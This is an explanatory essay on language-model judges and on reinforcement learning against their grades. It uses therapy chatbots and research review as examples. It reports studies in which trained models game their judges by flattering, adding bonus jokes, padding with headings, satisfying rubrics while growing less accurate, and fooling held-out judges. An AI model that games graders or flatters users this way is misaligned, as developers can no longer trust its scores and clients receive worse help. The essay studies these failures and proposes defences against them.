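Lu and colleagues conclude that language models can check whether research is correct but not whether it matters. Their evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. With only 18 published papers, the intervals are wide, and GPT-5's interval for significance overlaps most of its interval for correctness. GPT-5 may have some ability to judge importance that the sample was too small to detect. A further test on 41 accounting papers showed a similar pattern, but only five of them were published in leading journals.

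Telling GPT-4o to give weight to importance didn't help. The researchers gave it a guide for referees in which Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer say that most submitted papers are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. The model's scores for originality and significance still predicted nothing, and its overall score stopped predicting publication.

### Judgement or imitation

Both studies use editors' decisions as the standard. A model could match those decisions by detecting good research, by detecting features common to the thousands of published papers in its training data, or by having memorised which papers were published. Lu and colleagues checked for memorisation by asking GPT-4o what had happened to each paper. Even when given the authors' names, it answered that it didn't know for 90% of the papers, and its occasional guesses didn't explain the result.

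GPT-4o's scores for significance didn't predict publication. They should have if the model had simply learned editors' tastes, since fashionable topics are easy to pick up from the published literature. The model could still have imitated editors in a subtler way. Its scores for exposition predicted publication about as well as its scores for correctness, and it may have rated papers as correct because they looked careful, with many robustness tests and cautious wording.

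Planting an error in an analysis tests whether a judge checks the reasoning or responds to appearances. If someone reverses a sign and leaves the prose alone, only a judge that checks the reasoning should lower its score. Lu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment of this kind, in which a language model found about half of the errors planted in short papers. When it had to choose the better of two abstracts, it was wrong more often than right.

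Papers that editors misjudged would be an even better test. Economists have documented classic papers that journals first rejected. A model that can judge quality would rate such papers above the average rejected one, while a model that imitates editors would reject them again. Today's models have the classics and their reputations in their training data, so the experiment needs recent rejected drafts and some years of waiting to see which become respected. Human referees often disagree about the same paper, so even an ideal judge could match their decisions only part of the time.

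### Tools for a human judge

An editor can use a language model without letting it decide anything. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, models wrote reviews that contained no scores or recommendations. Lu and colleagues report that authors and committee members rated these reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors. The economics journal *Econometrica* checks conditionally accepted papers with an AI tool that looks for technical and expository problems, but its referees still have to form their own view. The AAAI-26 ratings show that people found the critiques useful, which is weaker evidence than better decisions would be. An editor also has to choose when to show referees a critique. If they read it before forming their own view, they may miss the same problems it missed, and their agreement with it would then be little evidence that it is right.

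Claim-by-claim checking is a second tool. In Haque and colleagues' version, one model splits a report into claims, and another opens each cited page and checks whether the page supports the claim. In the comparison with the first firm, the cited sources supported 86% of the claims in reports from OpenAI's research tool and 53% of those in reports from Grok's. This could save an editor an afternoon of checking on an article with forty figures.

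A person still needs to check the errors the model flags. When the researchers ran it on the professional analysts' reports, which often lack citations, it classed 4.7% of the first firm's claims as errors. Most of these turned out to come from rounding or conflicting sources. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes another kind of false alarm, in which a judge blamed a writer for mistakes the writer had only reported. Three capable models did the same when their verdicts were scored in the same way. If the writer of the article about rents reports that a bank wrongly expected rents to fall by 2%, such a checker could mark the 2% as the writer's error.

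Neither tool helps much in deciding whether wages deserve more than a paragraph. Debate tries to address that. One model argues that the article's forecast is sound, another argues that it isn't, and each can reply to the other before the editor decides. The opponent has a reason to point out what the author left out, so the editor only has to assess the objection, not come up with it. But the editor still has to decide how much the objection matters, and a skilful opponent could make a minor gap sound fatal.

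There is little evidence on using debate to judge analytical writing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes a debate experiment but lists missing raw outputs as a serious limitation. For a direct test, economists could plant faults in articles, including misquoted figures, contradictions and omitted causes. Editors would be randomly assigned to review the articles with no help, a critique, a claim check or a debate. The researchers would then record how many faults each group found, how many sound passages it wrongly marked as faulty and how many hours it took.

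## What happens when a model is trained against the grade

When a model is trained on grades, the grader's mistakes change what the model writes. The developer changes the model after every batch of scores, so whatever raises the score becomes more common, including things the developer never meant to reward. By contrast, when an editor who overrates polished prose misjudges an article that is already written, the mistake doesn't change the article.

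### From scores to behaviour

Training a model against a grade is called reinforcement learning. For a therapy chatbot, a developer might have the model hold four sessions with the same simulated client. The sessions differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A model judge gives each session a score, called the *reward*. Software then adjusts the model so that it is slightly more likely to write what it wrote in the above-average sessions and slightly less likely to write what it wrote in the others.

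The developer repeats this with thousands of clients. Most of the studies below use a version called GRPO, which computes for each session:

*advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores*

If the four sessions score 30, 34, 36 and 40 on the CTRS, their advantages are about −1.4, −0.3, +0.3 and +1.4. A judge that gave every session ten points too many would produce the same advantages, so general leniency does no harm here. But if the judge gives ten extra points only to the weakest session, because the therapist keeps complimenting the client, that session ties for first place and training makes the compliments more likely.

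### When the score is quality plus flattery

A grade can be good enough for measuring and still fail as a target. Suppose a judge responds to flattery as the readers in Cunningham's model respond to polish:

*score = quality + flattery*

Suppose four human therapists have quality scores of 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the judge gives each of them two to four extra points for flattery. The judge still ranks them correctly, and a clinic could reasonably use its scores. A developer then trains a model that starts with a quality of 40. Each training step can add either one point of quality, through better questions, or four points of flattery, through more compliments.

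| | Quality | Flattery | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human therapist | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| Model before training | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| After ten steps towards better questions | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| After ten steps towards more compliments | 40 | 42 | 82 |
| The same, if compliments take time away from questions | 35 | 42 | 77 |

The model that gives compliments outscores the best therapist without having improved. In the last row it has become worse, yet it still scores far above the 52 it would have earned by asking better questions. The judge ranked the human therapists accurately only because they all flattered about equally, which is no longer true once a model is trained against the grade.

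Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score in nearly the same way, as true quality plus bias plus random noise. They define *reward hacking* as training that raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. To study it, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a deliberately biased score that included a fixed bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, blessings or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to get the bonus.

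This happened as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It tended to happen earlier when the feature already appeared in good answers, probably because training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. A model trained on therapy sessions may learn flattery easily for the same reason, since kind words often accompany good therapy.

The bonus could undo the benefit of training. On a benchmark of health questions, the untrained model scored 42.8. It reached 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The bonuses for certain words and for blessings did less damage, and those models scored slightly higher than the untrained model.

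### Exploited judges

The LessWrong post *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* describes an experiment with no planted bias, in which Qwen3-8B wrote jokes and GPT-4.1 scored them. When the judge rated only how funny each joke was, Qwen repeated classic jokes. The experimenter then wrote a rubric that also rewarded originality, and Qwen began writing absurd jokes, often with a "bonus joke" at the end. GPT-4.1 gave one of these 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, and the experimenter disagreed. A third version asked only about humour but told the judge to bear originality in mind. The scores again rose steadily, but the jokes were still not funny. The evidence is informal because the only human judges were the experimenter and some commenters.

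*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a similar accident with factual questions. The model learned to add headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context, which raised the scores GPT-4o gave without improving the answers. On one set of questions, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. A developer can test for this by reformatting answers and having the judge score them again.

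Rubrics don't prevent the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using rubrics and a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that took no part in training graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from 31% to about 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were only stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout but would still have risen along with GPT-4o-mini's.

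Weak judges cause part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) examined the medical criteria that a model had newly learned to satisfy, according to the judge used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these verdicts that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

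The rest of the problem comes from the rubrics. Even when the model was trained with the better judge, the panel preferred its medical answers on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without one. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this imbalance is consistent with the result but doesn't prove what caused it.

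A model trained on such a rubric for the article about rents would probably learn to include a paragraph each on wages, import prices and the central bank. The training would give it little reward for leaving out a dubious claim or deciding which paragraph mattered most.

### Training a therapist on the CTRS

The most relevant experiment for therapy is the training experiment in TherapyGym. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B play the therapist and another small model play clients drawn from 13,093 invented profiles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge they had earlier compared with experts, scored 17,920 conversations of ten messages each. The run cost about $700, most of it for the judge.

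The reward added up nine CTRS skills and subtracted a penalty for each of four kinds of safety failure:

*reward = sum of the nine skill scores, each divided by 6 − 0.1 × number of safety failures*

In symbols:

*R = Σᵢ (CTRSᵢ / 6) − 0.1 × Σⱼ Fⱼ*

Here CTRSᵢ is the score from 0 to 6 on skill *i*, and Fⱼ is 1 if the judge reports failure *j* and 0 otherwise. As written, the formula adds about 0.17 to the reward for one extra point on a single skill and subtracts 0.10 for overlooking a client's suicidal remark. Huang and colleagues tried larger penalties, but these often pushed the reward below zero early on and made training unstable. That would be surprising if the software added the skill scores, because the untrained model's nine scores already came to about 1.4. The software may have averaged them instead, in which case a failure lowers the reward about as much as losing five points on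 one skill.

The two CBT practitioners who had helped test the judge then rated 20 conversations from each version of the model, without knowing which version had produced which conversation. The skill scores below run from 0 to 1, and the safety figures are the average rate of the four kinds of failure.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, rated by experts | 0.15 | 0.57 |
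| Skills, rated by the model judge | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Safety failures, found by experts | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Safety failures, found by the model judge | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The favourable reading is that the model learned CBT skills. The experts' scores rose almost exactly as much as the judge's, which should not have happened if the model had only exploited quirks of Claude. The experts were two practitioners who co-authored the paper, but an outside clinician who rated 20 of the conversations blind also found a large gain, from 0.19 to 0.69. Two other model judges agreed on the direction of the change. With two different client simulators, scores also rose on guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques, which the reward had left out.

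The gain is less impressive as evidence for reinforcement learning in particular. The untrained model had instructions to do little more than act as a professional CBT therapist and be concise. In a separate comparison, software that only rewrote those instructions raised the judge's average score from 0.23 to 0.49, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.59. Rewriting the instructions therefore produced about 70% of the improvement without changing the model.

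An average of 0.57 corresponds to about 38 out of 66 on the full CTRS, just below the usual pass mark of 40. The experts also found that the trained model still failed to address a crisis in about a fifth of the conversations.

The experts' ratings can't rule out the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics, because the experts scored the conversations on the same scale that the model was trained on. To check for it, clinicians could read pairs of conversations without a scale and say which therapist they would rather send a client to. Because the clients were simulated, the study also couldn't show whether the therapy improves symptoms.

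The result depends closely on what the developer rewards. When Huang and colleagues removed the safety penalty in a further run, the model judge's skill score still rose to 0.53, but the rate of safety failures increased from 0.38 to 0.43. With the penalty, it had fallen to 0.13.

### Accuracy and approval

Developers could ask users whether they were satisfied instead of using expert scales. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested what users approve of by comparing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two "sycophantic" versions were told to agree with and praise the user to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions.

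When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the baseline.

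This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answers and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test. Participants may also have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users a good deal. Training on such ratings would therefore discourage the objective version's behaviour, but it wouldn't necessarily produce extreme flattery.

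In therapy, the same ratings could discourage what makes a session useful. Participants became less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline, although the difference was only borderline significant after correction for the number of tests. Becoming less confident may feel like losing an argument in a policy discussion, but in the session about the friends, the therapist was working towards a drop in the client's confidence from 80 to 55.

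A chatbot trained on clients' satisfaction might instead tell the client that they are wonderful and that a friend who takes three days to reply is inconsiderate. The client might leave in a better mood than after half an hour of examining evidence, and wouldn't have the awkward homework of inviting someone for a walk. But they would have learned nothing about whether their friends find them a burden, and might now be angry with one of them. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment on personal conflicts in which sycophantic AI made users more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

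Clients' opinions still matter, because a client who dreads the sessions may stop coming, and clients' ratings of the alliance predict recovery better than experts' ratings of competence. But those clients were rating therapists who had not been optimised to get high ratings. Alliance questionnaires include questions about whether client and therapist respect each other, and respect is where the objective version did worst by comparison. Asking the client again a month later, when they know how the walk went, would reward reassurance less, but it would slow training.

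Discomfort isn't a sign of quality either. A therapist can upset a client by being careless or cruel, and a developer who rewarded low satisfaction would get more carelessness and cruelty.

### Fresh comments from experts

A judge's faults matter more the longer a model trains against it, so one remedy is to update the judge along the way. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this for "fuzzy" work that experts can assess but no program can verify. Their procedure repeats four steps:

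1. Train the model against a cheap judge.
2. Stop when the expert's grades begin to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. Have the expert write comments on the model's latest outputs.
4. Use the comments to improve the cheap judge, and resume training.

The comments need to be fresh because training changes what the model writes. Comments on its early stories can't cover a trick it learned later.

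There were two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote equally long plans for experiments in AI safety research. In both, a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on this expert's grades, which needed up to about 100,000 of them. They then asked how much of the resulting improvement the cheaper methods could achieve:

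*share recovered = gain with the cheaper method / gain with the expert grading everything*

| How the cheap judge learned | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No comments from the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Comments turned into a rubric | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge retrained on the comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

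Retraining the judge worked much better than giving it a rubric. For the research plans, the rubric was no better than having no comments. Retraining also required the expert's written comments. When the judge learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the model began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. Comments alone worked as well as comments and scores together, which helps supervisors who find it easier to say what a therapist missed than to choose between a 3 and a 4.

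The savings are large, but the remaining work is still far more than most clinics could do. The smallest retraining run for the stories began with 3,000 expert assessments and added 1,500 at each update. If each assessment meant listening to an hour-long session, a supervisor would need more than a year and a half of full-time work before training could start. Since the "expert" was a language model, the study doesn't show how well the method works with human experts who disagree.

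*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a variant that instead updates the penalties during training, using a large model to look for newly exploited patterns. The tasks were creative writing and writing the next reply to a counselling patient. Yang and colleagues' remedy is simpler and needs no new grades. At each step, their software ignores a random third to half of the rubric's criteria, so no single trick raises the grade every time. On the scientific questions, this raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50% to 57%, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak.

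### Other judges and real outcomes

A judge kept out of training can show when to stop. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, a developer using the stronger judge's scores would have kept the model from step 240, although the training score was still rising. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the cheap one, which matters less for occasional checks. But if the developer keeps choosing whichever version that judge scores highest, the judge soon stops being independent, because its scores then shape the model too.

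A held-out judge can also share the training judge's weaknesses from the start. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that learned to write responses that earned high scores without doing what the user had asked. These responses also deceived a stronger judge that had taken no part in training the model, which is not very surprising because the training judge had learned to imitate it. But they deceived GPT-4.1 as well, which had no such connection. On a public test of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the small model's responses to those of a much more capable model about 90% of the time. A decline in a held-out judge's scores is therefore more informative than an improvement, and people should read some of the outputs in either case.

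A commenter on the joke experiment suggested another remedy, which is to use several different judges during training. This helps only to the extent that the judges have different faults. In the flattery example, suppose two judges give four points for each step towards compliments and a third gives none. The average is 2.7 points, compared with one point for better questions, so training still favours compliments. Taking the lowest of the three scores would remove the incentive, but only because one judge gives no points for flattery.

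*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four small models, including the one in training, as the reward. The researchers could check the answers, so they could see that accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Larger judges might have delayed the fall, but a badly timed question in therapy is harder to detect than a mathematical error.

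Outcomes are the only check here that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. They come too late to serve as the reward, but before releasing a new version, a developer can randomly assign clients to the old or the new chatbot and see whether the one with the higher scores also helps them more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would need:

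*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 clients in each group*

A trial on a popular chatbot could recruit that many participants quickly. It would probably miss a rare danger, such as a reply that encourages one client in a thousand to stop taking medication, so clinicians would still have to read conversations to look for it.

For economic analysis, the equivalent is to have the old and new models forecast the same figures before the figures are published. With enough forecasts, this would show whether the new model had learned to sound certain without becoming more accurate.
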